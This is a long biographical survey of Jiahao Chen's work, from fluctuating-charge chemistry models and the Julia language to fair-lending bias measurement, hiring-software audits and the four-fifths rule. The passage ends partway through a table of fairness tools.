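# Jiahao Chen: from computational chemistry to AI fairness in banking and city government

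## Computational chemistry and the Julia language, to 2017

Jiahao Chen is a Singapore-born computational scientist who has worked on theoretical chemistry, then the Julia programming language, then machine learning in banks and city government. He earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2009 and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Peerlist's *Jiahao Chen*, a CV he supplied, he worked at the bank Capital One from March 2017 and at JPMorgan Chase from March 2019 to October 2021. He then joined a hiring-software startup and founded a consultancy, Responsible AI LLC. City & State's *The Adams administration quietly hired its first AI czar. Who is he?* (2024) reported that he became New York City's director of AI and machine learning in mid-January 2024.

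Two legal terms matter for Chen's later career. A protected class is a group, defined for example by race or sex, that the law protects from discrimination. Disparate impact is, in US law, discrimination through a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected class without sufficient justification. Chen's early work was unrelated to these concepts and started with the electric charges on atoms.

### Fluctuating charges at Illinois

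Chen first went to Illinois on a Singapore government scholarship and graduated in chemistry in 2002. He then did two years of military service at Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, where he made optical materials and simulated quantum computing devices. In August 2004 he returned to Illinois for a PhD in chemical physics under the theoretical chemist Todd Martínez.

There he worked on a problem with how chemists simulate large molecules. They use a force field, a formula that gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms from its bond lengths, its angles and the charges on the atoms. Most force fields assign each atom a fixed charge. But electrons shift as molecules approach each other, and ignoring this can make the results qualitatively wrong. Chen's thesis, *Theory and applications of fluctuating-charge models* (2009), gives the example of a chloride ion in a small droplet of water.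 The simulated ion stays in the middle of the droplet when charges are fixed, but when they can respond it sits at the surface, which is where the experimental evidence places it.

Fluctuating-charge models recompute the charges whenever the atoms move, and they do it cheaply, with two parameters per atom. Electronegativity (χ) measures how strongly an atom pulls on electrons, and hardness (η) how much it resists a build-up of charge. The energy of a set of charges q is

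E = Σᵢ (χᵢqᵢ + ½ηᵢqᵢ²) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ qᵢqⱼJᵢⱼ

where Jᵢⱼ is the electrical interaction between atoms i and j, which fades as they separate. The model picks the charges that make E smallest while the total charge stays fixed. For a neutral molecule of two atoms, the charge on atom 1 comes out as

q₁ = (χ₂ − χ₁) / (η₁ + η₂ − 2J₁₂)

As the atoms move apart, J₁₂ goes to zero but the numerator doesn't change, so some charge remains at any distance. *QTPIE* (Chen and Martínez, 2008) reports that QEq, the standard model of this kind, leaves a charge of 0.394 (in units of the electron's charge) on sodium and the opposite charge on chlorine at infinite separation, where both should be zero. This is a serious defect in any simulation of a chemical reaction, since reactions break bonds.

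Their solution was QTPIE, short for "charge transfer with polarization current equilibration". It calculates how much charge has passed between each pair of atoms, rather than calculating the charge on each atom directly; an atom's charge is the sum of what it has gained and lost. This change alone doesn't affect the results, but it allows the electronegativity difference for each pair to depend on distance. Chen and Martínez multiplied that difference by the overlap between the two atoms' orbitals, the regions their electrons occupy. The overlap shrinks towards zero as the atoms separate, and it multiplies the numerator in the two-atom formula, so the leftover charge vanishes.

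They tested the model on sodium chloride, water and phenol, keeping QEq's parameters so that any improvement had to come from the new form of the equation. Sodium and chlorine correctly became neutral when far apart. The details of the transition were still wrong, because the real molecule switches quite abruptly from ionic to neutral, which only a full quantum calculation would capture. In water, the departing hydrogen correctly lost its charge, but the oxygen kept too much. Adjusting a single scaling factor made the charges agree well with quantum calculations over the range of distances, and the same value worked for bond angles from 60° to 150°.

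The results for polarizability, the ease with which an electric field shifts a molecule's charge, were more mixed. For phenol's largest component, QTPIE gave 13.0 cubic ångströms and the older QEq model gave 24.6, against a quantum reference of 13.7. Chen and Martínez describe the agreement within the plane of the molecule as good. That is fair for phenol but not for water's second in-plane component, where QTPIE gave 0.65 against a reference of 1.37 and QEq was closer at 1.23. Neither model allows any response at right angles to a flat molecule, because charge can only move between atoms and all the atoms lie in the plane.

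Working in pairs also required more computation, because a molecule with n atoms has roughly n² pair variables, only n − 1 of which are independent. In *A unified theoretical framework for fluctuating-charge models* (2008), Chen and Martínez showed that QTPIE can be rewritten exactly in terms of ordinary atomic charges. This reduced the computation considerably while keeping the correct behaviour at long range.

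### Random matrices at MIT

In his thesis, Chen thanks Troy Van Voorhis, a theoretical chemist at MIT, for discussing the research with him. Chen's next work came from Van Voorhis's department and dealt with disordered materials, in which the atoms' positions or energies vary at random. Physicists describe such a material with a Hamiltonian, a matrix whose eigenvalues are the energies available to an electron. The density of states is the distribution of those energies, averaged over the disorder. The brute-force way to find it is to generate thousands of random matrices and compute each one's eigenvalues.

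Chen, Hontz and colleagues (2012), in *Error analysis of free probability approximations to the density of states*, looked for a way round this in free probability, a theory of random quantities for which the order of multiplication matters, as it does for matrices. Their test case was a chain of sites, each with a random energy and a link of strength J to its neighbours. They split the Hamiltonian into two easy matrices, one holding the random energies and the other the links. One can't simply add their eigenvalues, because the matrices generally have different eigenvectors. Free probability supplies a rule for combining the eigenvalues, which is exact for very large matrices when one set of eigenvectors points in completely random directions relative to the other. The two halves of a real Hamiltonian don't meet that condition, so the rule is an approximation, and the paper's contribution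 was to work out how accurate it is.

The method was to compare moments, the averages of successive powers of the eigenvalues. The first moment is the mean, the second determines the spread, and higher ones capture finer features of the shape. For this split, the first seven moments agree exactly. The eighth differs because of a single term, which free probability sets to zero but which is actually 2J⁴σ⁴, where σ is the strength of the disorder. This error has little effect on the density because it is divided by 8!, or 40,320. The approximation closely matched exact calculations on 5,000 samples of 2,000-by-2,000 matrices for weak, moderate and strong disorder. The accuracy depended heavily on how the matrix was split. A different split, into two-by-two blocks, gave an incorrect fourth moment and an uneven fit.

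In the limit of large matrices, the good approximation coincides with the coherent potential approximation, which condensed-matter physicists already used. They also already knew which term made it fail. Chen and colleagues added an account of the size of the error. With Matthew Welborn and Van Voorhis, Chen extended the approach to more complicated lattices in *Accurate densities of states for disordered systems from free probability* (2013). The error again first appeared in the eighth moment, except when the links fluctuated too, in which case only the first five moments stayed exact. Researchers still use the general technique. *Density of states of quantum systems from free probability theory* (2025) reviews many systems where it is reasonably accurate and some where it isn't accurate enough.

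The 2012 paper also shows how Chen moved from chemistry to programming languages, since one of its co-authors was Alan Edelman, an MIT mathematician and one of the four creators of Julia. The 2013 paper ended with the prospect of faster numerical methods for combining the two densities, which is more a computing problem than a chemical one. Chen's Peerlist CV dates his post as an MIT research scientist from October 2013 to February 2017, and by 2014 he was publishing with Edelman from the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

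### Julia and multiple dispatch

Edelman, Jeff Bezanson, Stefan Karpinski and Viral Shah started Julia in 2009 because scientists were writing programs in languages that were easy to use but slow, then having to rewrite the working programs in faster ones. They announced Julia in 2012. It now has more than a million users, according to MIT News' *How an MIT research project became a global programming language*.

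The central idea in Julia is multiple dispatch: the language chooses which code to run for a function by looking at the types of all its arguments. Take the sum of an ordinary number and a complex number, say 2 + (3 + 4i). In Julia one can define this case in a line:

`+(x::Real, z::Complex) = complex(x+real(z), imag(z))`

When the first argument is real and the second complex, the line adds the real number to the complex number's real part and leaves the imaginary part unchanged, which gives 5 + 4i. In many object-oriented languages, the code for "+" belongs to the type of the left-hand argument, so either the code for ordinary numbers has to handle complex ones or the programmer needs a workaround. Julia attaches the rule to the pair of argument types, so someone who invents a new kind of number can add rules for combining it with the old kinds without changing the existing code.

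*Array Operators Using Multiple Dispatch* (Bezanson, Chen and colleagues, 2014) applied this to arrays, the grids of numbers on which most scientific programs depend. Chen was the only one of the five authors who wasn't a creator of the language. Their example was whether a single row taken from a table should stay two-dimensional or become a plain list, a question with no agreed answer. Many languages set the answer deep in the compiler, but in Julia two lines of ordinary code sorted the indexes by type and worked out the shape of the result. The rule at the time dropped dimensions at the end if the user had picked a single position in them. Anyone who preferred another rule, such as dropping all single-position dimensions wherever they came, could change those two lines. The authors wanted specialists to be able to experiment, and said explicitly that they weren't arguing for a particular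 rule.

Flexibility of this kind usually makes a language slow, because the program has to check types as it runs. Julia's compiler works out many of the types in advance and chooses which code to use before running it. *Fast Flexible Function Dispatch in Julia* (2018), which Chen wrote with Bezanson and Jake Bolewski, describes how Julia also compiles a specialised version of a general function when a program needs one. With some definitions, the compiler can't tell how many values a function will return, so it has to use less specific types.

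Julia's developers relied on multiple dispatch. Bezanson and colleagues counted an average of 5.86 definitions per function in Julia's base library, while none of the nine other systems they compared exceeded 2.51. For 47 Julia operators such as "+", the average was 28. These counts measure use and don't by themselves show that the design was better, but they fit the group's argument that multiple dispatch is particularly useful in technical computing.

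### Timing programs in a noisy computer

Julia is designed to be fast, so its developers need to detect changes that make it slower. This is difficult because the same program on the same machine takes a different time on each run. Other processes interrupt it, and its data may or may not be in fast memory. In *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* (2016), Chen and Jarrett Revels, a software engineer in the same group, sought a measure of speed that would stay stable from run to run.

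They started from the premise that nearly all these disturbances add time. (Processors that change their clock speed are an exception, so the researchers assumed that the user had set the machine to full performance.) A measured time is then the true time plus any delays and a small clock error. If so, the smallest measurement has the least delay, and the minimum is the natural estimate of the true time.

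The mean and median, the more usual choices, did worse than the minimum on real Julia programs. A few very slow runs raise the mean. The median is less sensitive to those runs, but it varied between trials when Chen and Revels repeatedly timed a program that sums selected elements of an array, taking 10,000 measurements in each trial. The results fell into two clusters, and the median depended on which cluster appeared. They could find no pattern that predicted which one would appear. The minimum showed no such split in any case they observed.

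Very short programs are also hard to time because they can finish faster than the clock can reliably measure. The standard remedy is to run the program n times in a row and divide the total time by n. This reduces the clock error by a factor of n, but Chen and Revels showed that it does not necessarily remove the delays. If an interruption occurred at every instruction, the average would be too high for any n. Their procedure therefore first estimates the running time roughly, again from a minimum, then chooses just enough repetitions to overcome the clock error and uses the time saved to take more measurements.

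They built the method into a Julia package called BenchmarkTools, which the language's developers used to check proposed changes against more than 1,300 test programs. They reported that within months it had caught dozens of changes that would have slowed some part of the standard library by at least 30%.

A decade later *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) objected that the method implicitly assumes noise is memoryless and sparse, meaning that a delay doesn't depend on what happened earlier and that delays are rare enough for some runs to escape them. The objection seems right to the extent that a machine can get stuck in a slow state, because every measurement, including the minimum, then contains the delay. The 2026 paper recommends using randomised experiments to estimate the difference in running time between two programs, rather than trying to find the true time of one.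 That advice is directly relevant to Julia's developers, who mostly wanted to compare the language before and after a change. The regressions they caught are still good evidence that the minimum was useful in practice, though we can't tell from them how many it missed.

### JuliaCon and the Julia Lab

Chen also helped to build the Julia community. He organised JuliaCon, the language's annual conference, from 2014 to 2016, according to his biography on the site of a Singapore AI conference, SCAI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023). The evidence is clearest for 2015, when he signed the call for participation as program chair and, according to the schedule of JuliaCon (2015), chaired a session on scientific applications. The website of the first JuliaCon, held in Chicago in June 2014, doesn't name him as an organiser, but it has no full list of organisers. The 2016 meeting at CSAIL drew 250 people, according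 to MIT News' *JuliaCon draws global users of a dynamic, easy-to-learn programming language*.

The same biography also claims that he "co-founded and led the Julia Lab", the MIT group behind the language, as does his speaker's page for the 2020 conference, JuliaCon's *Jiahao Chen* (2020). MIT's own sources differ. MIT News credits the founding to Julia's co-creators and dates it to around 2009, the year Chen finished his doctorate in Illinois. The lab's membership page, Julia Lab's *Current members*, lists Edelman as principal investigator and Chen among the alumni as "Research Scientist". The 2009 date may be imprecise, since the language was then little more than an exchange of emails, and a research scientist can run a group's daily work without being its principal investigator. But the claim that he co-founded the lab rests on Chen's word, as does the biography's figure of more than 120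 Julia packages written by him.

He left MIT for industry in early 2017 but kept up with the language. At that year's JuliaCon, he gave a talk on "how to take vector transposes seriously", which traced the history of a long and heated argument among Julia's developers over what "vector" should mean (Julia, 2017).

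## Fair lending research at Capital One and JPMorgan, 2017 to 2021

Chen left MIT because the machine learning that interested him was increasingly happening in companies. He joined Capital One expecting to work on neural networks, but the first models he put into production used logistic regression and naïve Bayes, decades-old methods that he had taught at MIT. According to his SCAI biography, he "felt like he'd suffered a bait and switch". He attributed this to regulation, which requires that people be able to understand how a model behaves and that the bank show it doesn't discriminate before using it. Logistic regression gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the weighted facts and turns the total into a probability, so it is easier to inspect than a neural network.

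At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Young Professionals Briefing*, a public discussion in early 2024, Chen recalled thinking "how hard could this be?" about the problem and said he was still working on some variant of it.

Chen's job titles differ between sources. The SCAI biography, dated December 2023, lists him as Senior Manager of Data Science at Capital One, where he started a responsible machine learning group, and then as a Director of AI Research at JPMorgan. His Peerlist CV, which runs to 2026, gives his titles as "Senior Manager, Machine Learning Research" at Capital One and "AI Research Director (Executive Director)" at JPMorgan. At the 2024 event he called himself a data scientist at Capital One and a founding member of JPMorgan's AI research department. These descriptions are compatible, but they all come from Chen.

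### The duties to explain and to test

If a lender that uses a model refuses someone credit because of information in a credit report, US fair lending law requires it to send a notice with the specific reasons. The lender must also be able to show that its decisions don't discriminate against a protected class. Chen set out what these requirements meant for machine learning in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018), a short position paper he wrote at Capital One for a workshop on recommender systems.

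The duty not to discriminate limits the data a model can use. Deliberately treating people differently by race is illegal, and a rule with a disparate impact may be too. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact claims in housing, but in 2018 their place in the main credit law was uncertain. A credit model has to avoid zip codes because they track race closely in the US. It may also need adjusting if it uses the length of someone's credit history, which tracks age. Marketing raises the same concerns. When a lender picks people from credit-bureau lists and writes to them, the law treats each letter as a firm offer of credit, so an algorithm that chooses the recipients is in effect making lending decisions.

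Chen wanted explainable models for more than writing refusal notices. He cited a Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of Americans had errors in their credit reports that could lead to worse terms, and noted that such problems correlate with race. A bank that can see why its model rejected someone may catch the error. This is a good argument for explanations, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. A lender can give a clear reason, such as a short credit history, that still counts against young people as a group, so someone also has to test the outcomes.

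He also proposed four hypotheses for experiments with human subjects, though he didn't test them in the paper:

- Different audiences need different explanations.
- People find directly measured facts, such as salary, clearer than composite scores.
- A simple approximation of the model around one applicant's case gives more satisfying explanations than the complex model itself.
- People's satisfaction with an explanation may not match statistical measures of its quality.

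### Measuring disparities without race data

To test outcomes by race, a lender needs to know its applicants' race. Mortgage lenders report it, but credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask, except as a voluntary question for compliance purposes. Regulators fill the gap with a proxy model, which estimates a person's unrecorded race or other protected class from data such as surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used one called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It takes census figures on how common each surname and each neighbourhood is within a racial group and combines them:

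P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(address | race)

The multiplication assumes that, among people of the same race, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. The CFPB's method supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. It also caused a political dispute, partly because studies had found that it exaggerated racial gaps and nobody had explained why.

Chen offered an explanation in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), written with Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Madeleine Udell, all of Cornell, and Geoffry Svacha. The paper, which appeared at a conference on algorithmic fairness in January 2019, compares two ways of turning a proxy model's probabilities into an estimate of the gap in approval rates between two groups.

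The usual method, the thresholded estimator, assigns a person to a group if the probability of membership exceeds some threshold, drops everyone who doesn't meet it for any group, and compares approval rates as if these assignments were correct. Chen and his co-authors proposed a weighted estimator, which splits each person between the groups according to their probabilities. Someone with a 70% probability of being white counts as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of an applicant from the other group.

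An invented example shows the difference. A lender receives 100 applications from each of two areas, and the proxy model uses only the area.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 applicants | 90 | 40 |
| Group 2 applicants | 10 | 60 |
| Approval rate, both groups | 50% | 80% |

The lender approves 77 of the 130 people in group 1 (59.2%) and 53 of the 70 in group 2 (75.7%), so the true gap is 16.5 points. With a threshold of 50%, the thresholded estimator labels everyone in A as group 1 and everyone in B as group 2, so it compares 50% with 80% and gives a gap of 30 points. It counts the 40 members of group 1 who live in B, where approval is easier, as members of group 2. The weighted estimator counts each applicant in A as 0.9 of a group 1 member and each applicant in B as 0.4 of one, and gets the true gap of 16.5 points.

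It gets the right answer because the two groups do equally well within each area. Suppose B instead approves 70% of group 1 and 86.7% of group 2. B's overall rate is still 80%, so neither estimate moves, but the true gap is now 25.3 points. The weighted estimator has missed all the unequal treatment inside B. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, its error in the approval rate of a group u is

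−E[Cov(1(G = u), Y | Z)] / P(G = u)

Here G is a person's true group, Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and Z is the information the proxy uses, in this case the area. The covariance measures whether members of group u do better or worse than their neighbours. In the example, the formula gives errors of +3.1 points for group 1 and −5.7 for group 2, and the difference between them is the missing 8.8 points.

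The thresholded estimator is harder to predict because it depends on differences both between and within areas, which can cancel each other out. Its estimate of 30 points is now closer to the truth than the weighted estimate, but only by coincidence.

The researchers tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. They estimated race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, because the public data leave out surnames, and compared the results with the recorded answers. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

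The main cause was segregation. Black and Hispanic applicants were less likely to get a loan in tracts where their own group predominated than in other tracts, and with a high threshold the labels came from those tracts. Asian and Pacific Islander applicants lived in more mixed areas, and for them the thresholded estimator could be too high or too low, while the weighted one was only slightly too low. The researchers warned against preferring low thresholds for their smaller error, because it came from two opposing errors that happened to offset each other.

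This explains the CFPB's overestimates well, though the test used only location and the CFPB also used surnames. The theory also assumes that the proxy's probabilities are correct, but a tract's mortgage applicants may differ from its residents. A more practical problem for a bank is that the weighted estimator is most useful when the bank already knows whether its estimate is too high or too low. That depends on how the bank treats neighbours of different races, which is what it was trying to find out.

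### Testing encrypted data

Chen moved to JPMorgan in March 2019. He gave a lecture that November, MIT CSAIL's *JP Morgan Tech Talk* (2019), and its abstract lists two research problems: measuring bias without protected-class labels and handling conflicting definitions of fairness.

A related problem arises when a bank does hold the protected data. Its compliance team can see customers' age or sex, but the machine learning team, which has most of the expertise needed to find hidden correlations, can't. In *CryptoCredit* (2020), Leo de Castro of MIT, Chen, and Antigoni Polychroniadou of JPMorgan addressed this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. The compliance team encrypts the whole dataset and sends it to the machine learning team, which trains one model without the protected feature and another with it, and returns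 both still encrypted. The compliance team then decrypts the models and compares their coefficients.

If another feature's coefficient changes a lot when age enters the model, that feature was probably standing in for age. For each feature, the test computes

W = (b − b′)² / (se² + se′²)

where b and b′ are its coefficients in the two models and se and se′ are their standard errors. A value above about 3.9 is significant at the 5% level. The compliance team withdraws any feature that fails, and the teams repeat the process until none does.

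They tried the test on 1994 census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Of 87 features, two changed significantly when age was added: never having married (W = 12.0) and being widowed (W = 4.4). Only the first remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When they reduced marital status to married or unmarried, no feature changed significantly and accuracy stayed at about 83%. A logistic regression on the same data showed no significant changes even with the original marital status categories.

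De Castro and his co-authors concluded that the adjusted model was independent of age, but their test can't establish this because it checks features one at a time, and a combination of them could still reveal age. The formula also treats the two coefficients as uncorrelated, although both are estimated from the same people's data. If they are positively correlated, as one would expect, the denominator is too large and the test misses real changes.

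The encryption looked practical. Training one encrypted logistic regression took about 45 minutes on a rented eight-core machine, but the training itself took only three. The rest was spent on a step that keeps long encrypted calculations correct, and the researchers expected to eliminate most of that time with the compliance team's help.

### Debiasing experiments

To remove a bias it has found, a bank has to choose a definition of fairness, and the definitions conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a model generally can't have equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for both. *FACT* (2020) presents a tool for analysing such conflicts. It starts from eight numbers, the true and false positives and negatives for each of two groups. Most definitions of group fairness are linear or quadratic functions of these numbers, so optimisation methods can find which definitions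 a model can satisfy together.

The same eight numbers appear in *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether three debiasing algorithms work. Chen's co-authors included the lead author, Ashrya Agrawal of the Birla Institute in India; Srijan Sood, Sameena Shah and Francois Buet-Golfouse of JPMorgan; Florian Pfisterer and Bernd Bischl of Munich; and Sebastian Vollmer of Warwick.

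One algorithm, reweighing, changes how much each training example counts. If a group has half as many approvals as it would if approval were unrelated to group, each of its approved members counts double. Another, equalized odds, keeps the model unchanged but randomly flips some of its predictions, with probabilities chosen to even out error rates across groups. The team's own algorithm, NLinProg, also flips predictions but can aim at other definitions of fairness. The team wrote the code in Julia and ran all three algorithms on nine datasets, including credit, criminal justice and medical records. They repeated the experiment on 100 different training and test splits of each dataset, and measured fairness only on the test data.

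Results varied widely from split to split. On four of the nine datasets, no algorithm reached the fairness target. On nearly all nine, some splits produced a model less fair than the original, so a bank that tested only one split could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. Agrawal and colleagues traced the instability to a statistical trade-off in which a fairness constraint adds variance. Part of that variance is inversely proportional to the protected group's share of the data, so debiasing is least reliable for small minorities. A simulation with 20,000 records showed the same pattern.

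In 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and algorithm, applying only part of the correction made the model fairer on new data than applying all of it did.

Some failures have a simpler cause. Standard reweighing is designed to equalize approval rates, and none of the nine experiments measured fairness that way. The researchers acknowledged this kind of mismatch when equalized odds made things worse in a follow-up test. The mismatch doesn't explain the scatter in NLinProg's results, since that algorithm was designed for the measure they were using. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) later compared 12 methods and found that some were less accurate on a Romanian bank's loans than their inventors had reported.

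### Explanations, reviews and the limits of metrics

From 2020 Chen wrote more about how banks work. Banks check, approve and monitor the models they rely on through procedures called model risk management. In *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (2020), Eren Kurshan of Columbia University, Hongda Shen of the University of Alabama and Chen described how badly these procedures suited machine learning. They wrote that reviews often took a year or longer and started again if a committee asked for a significant change. The bank froze the model in the meantime, although fraudsters could change tactics within days. Reviewers also restricted neural networks, which fits what Chen had found at Capital One.

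They proposed building the checks into the system around the model. Software would monitor fairness and data quality continuously, alert staff, and switch to a backup model for any group where bias appeared. The design was untested, and they said it would not guarantee compliance. Monitoring fairness also requires data on who belongs to which group, so missing race data is a problem here too.

Chen had also become warier of explanation tools. In 2018 he had speculated that approximations such as LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, would satisfy people best. In *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (2021), he and his JPMorgan colleague Victor Storchan listed reasons not to rely on LIME or SHAP, both of which score how much each input contributed to a decision. Different tools often gave conflicting results, as the bank had also found internally. When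 two inputs carry the same information, SHAP divides the contribution between them, so an important factor can look minor. A company can also manipulate the scores by changing how its model behaves on inputs that never occur in practice.

They cited evidence that people trust such explanations too much, whatever their expertise. That weakens the case for the experiments Chen had proposed in 2018, since an explanation can satisfy people and still be wrong. Too much detail can also let outsiders reconstruct a confidential model. Applicants had already worked out the "5/24" credit card rule at Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, by comparing decisions.

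Chen and his colleagues raised their objections to fairness metrics in two 2021 papers. In *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021) argued that researchers concentrated on narrow technical criteria while much of the harm came from trade secrecy, poor data from brokers, and executives who had little contact with ethics staff. A metric applied to a model also doesn't account for the person who uses the model's output to make the final decision. In *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI*, Kurshan, Chen and colleagues (2021) added that a measure that helps a protected class now may hurt it later. They also described a perverse incentive: some teams avoid the subject of fairness unless a regulator insists, because reviewers expect them to justify their fairness criterion against every viable alternative, and the list keeps growing.

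The Apple Card investigation, which Chen and Storchan discuss, illustrates the difference between passing a test and being fair. New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the card treated spouses unequally. It found no breach of fair lending law, because differences in the spouses' credit reports explained the results, but it said the law needed strengthening.

Both papers on metrics survey problems but have no new data on how common each one is. Neither rejects measurement. Chen, Storchan and Kurshan say that leaving race out of a model and assuming the result is fair is a discredited approach, and they want organisations to collect demographic data to check for fairness. More recent evidence suggests that too little measurement is the more common fault. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, only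 three of 26 practitioners used explicit fairness metrics to validate their systems.

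## Auditing hiring software and founding Responsible AI LLC, 2021 to 2023

In October 2021 Chen left JPMorgan for a startup. His Peerlist CV gives his title there as "Co-founder and Chief Technology Officer" but omits the company's name. The startup was almost certainly Parity, a firm that audited AI systems for bias. The preprint *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives Parity as his affiliation, and the company issued the paper as a technical report. Chen also lists Parity Technologies among his past employers on the *About Jiahao* page of his consultancy's website, Responsible AI LLC.

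It is less clear whether he co-founded Parity. In the same biography, Chen writes that he "co-founded a startup", again without naming it, and signed its first "revenue sustaining customer" within six months. But *Dr Rumman Chowdhury*, a profile from OxCAIGG, an Oxford commission on AI governance, lists Chowdhury, who had led Accenture's work on responsible AI, as Parity's founder and chief executive. Liz O'Sullivan, who later became chief executive, credited her direction to meeting Chowdhury "of Parity One" and Chen "of JPMorgan Chase and Capital One" in an interview with Aatresh and Hoffer, *Artificial Intelligence's Past, Present, and Future*. This suggests that Parity already existed while Chen worked at the bank. Chen is the only source for his description of himself as a co-founder, though it may be defensible, since people who join a young company and rebuild it sometimes count as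 co-founders.

### The Beamery audit

A bias audit tests whether an automated system's results differ between protected classes. Parity looked at more than results when it audited Beamery, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters. Beamery (2022) announced the completed audit on 1 November. O'Sullivan explained the work in Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias*, though her account mixes this audit with Parity's general practice.

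Parity first asked whether machine learning suited the task. O'Sullivan said that some prospective clients had measured their models properly but were using AI for something it couldn't or shouldn't do. The auditors then interviewed people who built the system, people who used it and people it affected. Companies often present a human decision-maker as a safeguard, but some people trust a machine too readily and others distrust it. O'Sullivan thought only interviews could reveal these attitudes.

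The auditors then examined the model, from data collection to live use. They measured how closely each input correlated with membership of a protected group, because details in a CV can reveal race or age, much as surnames and addresses do in a proxy model. They also checked whether the training data were balanced, whether the test data resembled the people the system would assess, and what the live system predicted about candidates. O'Sullivan warned that averages over very large numbers of people can hide harm to some of them, and that audits need repeating because each covers only one point in time.

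Beamery gave no figures in its announcement, although it offered customers a summary. The company had also chosen its own auditor. O'Sullivan acknowledged that a client takes on extra liability when an audit uncovers a problem, but argued that leniency only lets clients' problems grow. Two years later, Beamery (2024) released results from a different auditor, Warden AI, on a dashboard with live updates.

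Chen's part in the 2022 audit is undocumented, and neither Beamery nor Computer Weekly named him. He was Parity's technology chief for at least some of that year, and he later put Beamery on a list of organisations that had sought his expertise, so he may well have worked on it. But he had started his own consultancy two months before the audit ended, and it is unclear when he left Parity. His CV shows the Parity job continuing into 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his later posts.

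### The four-fifths rule and the law

While at Parity, Chen helped write a critique of a common shortcut in his new industry based on the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a hiring procedure when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Computer scientists had turned the rule into a general measure of fairness and called it "disparate impact", after the much larger body of law. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, then at Princeton, Michael McKenna of Parity and Chen argued that this misrepresented the law. Watkins and Chen (2024) published an expanded version at a conference on algorithmic fairness, with more on the rule's history.

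California regulators were using the rule by 1972. Watkins and Chen found no official reason for the 80% figure, but they cite an anecdotal account that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to decide which employers to investigate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, then faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

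A disparate impact case has up to three stages. The plaintiff must first establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. That usually takes statistics showing that a particular practice screens out a protected class. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. Few plaintiffs win this way, according to Raghavan and Kim in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

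Even the opening stage involves a lot of judgement. Watkins and Chen give the example of women who allege discrimination in the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn. They ask whether the right comparison is with Brooklyn's population or all of New York City's, since the fire department recruits from the whole city. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The choice of statistical test can matter too. In a 2016 case in San Francisco, one side's expert found a significant disparity and the other's found none, mainly because they used different tests.

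The four-fifths rule involves no statistical test, so it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a large employer has 10,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 50% of one and 45% of the other. The ratio is 0.90, so the employer passes, but if both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this wide would occur less than once in 100 billion tries. A small employer that selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other has a ratio of 0.60 and fails, though the rates would have been equal if one job had gone to the other group. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers, puts the probability of a gap at least this big arising by chance at 65%.

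Courts therefore give more weight to significance tests. In 2021 a federal court held that an employer's compliance with the four-fifths rule wasn't a sufficient defence, because other tests had shown a significant disparity.

The version used in software comes from a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, who defined disparate impact as

P(selected | minority) / P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

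Watkins and Chen described the changes needed to get from the 1978 guidelines to this formula. Regulators generally treated a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, but the formula defines disparate impact as a low ratio. It also extends the guidelines' scope from employment to any yes-or-no decision. The guidelines compare each racial group with whichever group has the highest rate, while the formula allows only two groups and always divides by the majority's rate.

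Changing the comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority, 70% of one minority and 42% of another. The second minority passes when compared with the majority, with a ratio of 0.84, but fails when compared with the group with the highest rate, with a ratio of 0.60. If the two minorities are equally large and the software merges them, their combined rate is 56%, so they appear to do better than the majority.

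Watkins and Chen offer a better formula, which divides every group's rate by the highest rate and reports the lowest result. They don't think it could replace the legal analysis, because it still leaves out the choice of population, the employer's defence and the search for alternatives. (Another formula in the paper, which treats the two groups symmetrically, contains a slip. Its upper limit should be 1/0.8, or 1.25, but they wrote 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5.)

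They also surveyed seven tools for measuring fairness, with download figures from February 2022 for the four open-source ones:

| Tool | Downloads | Name for the ratio | Suggests 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairlearn | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| IBM AI Fairness 360 | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes |
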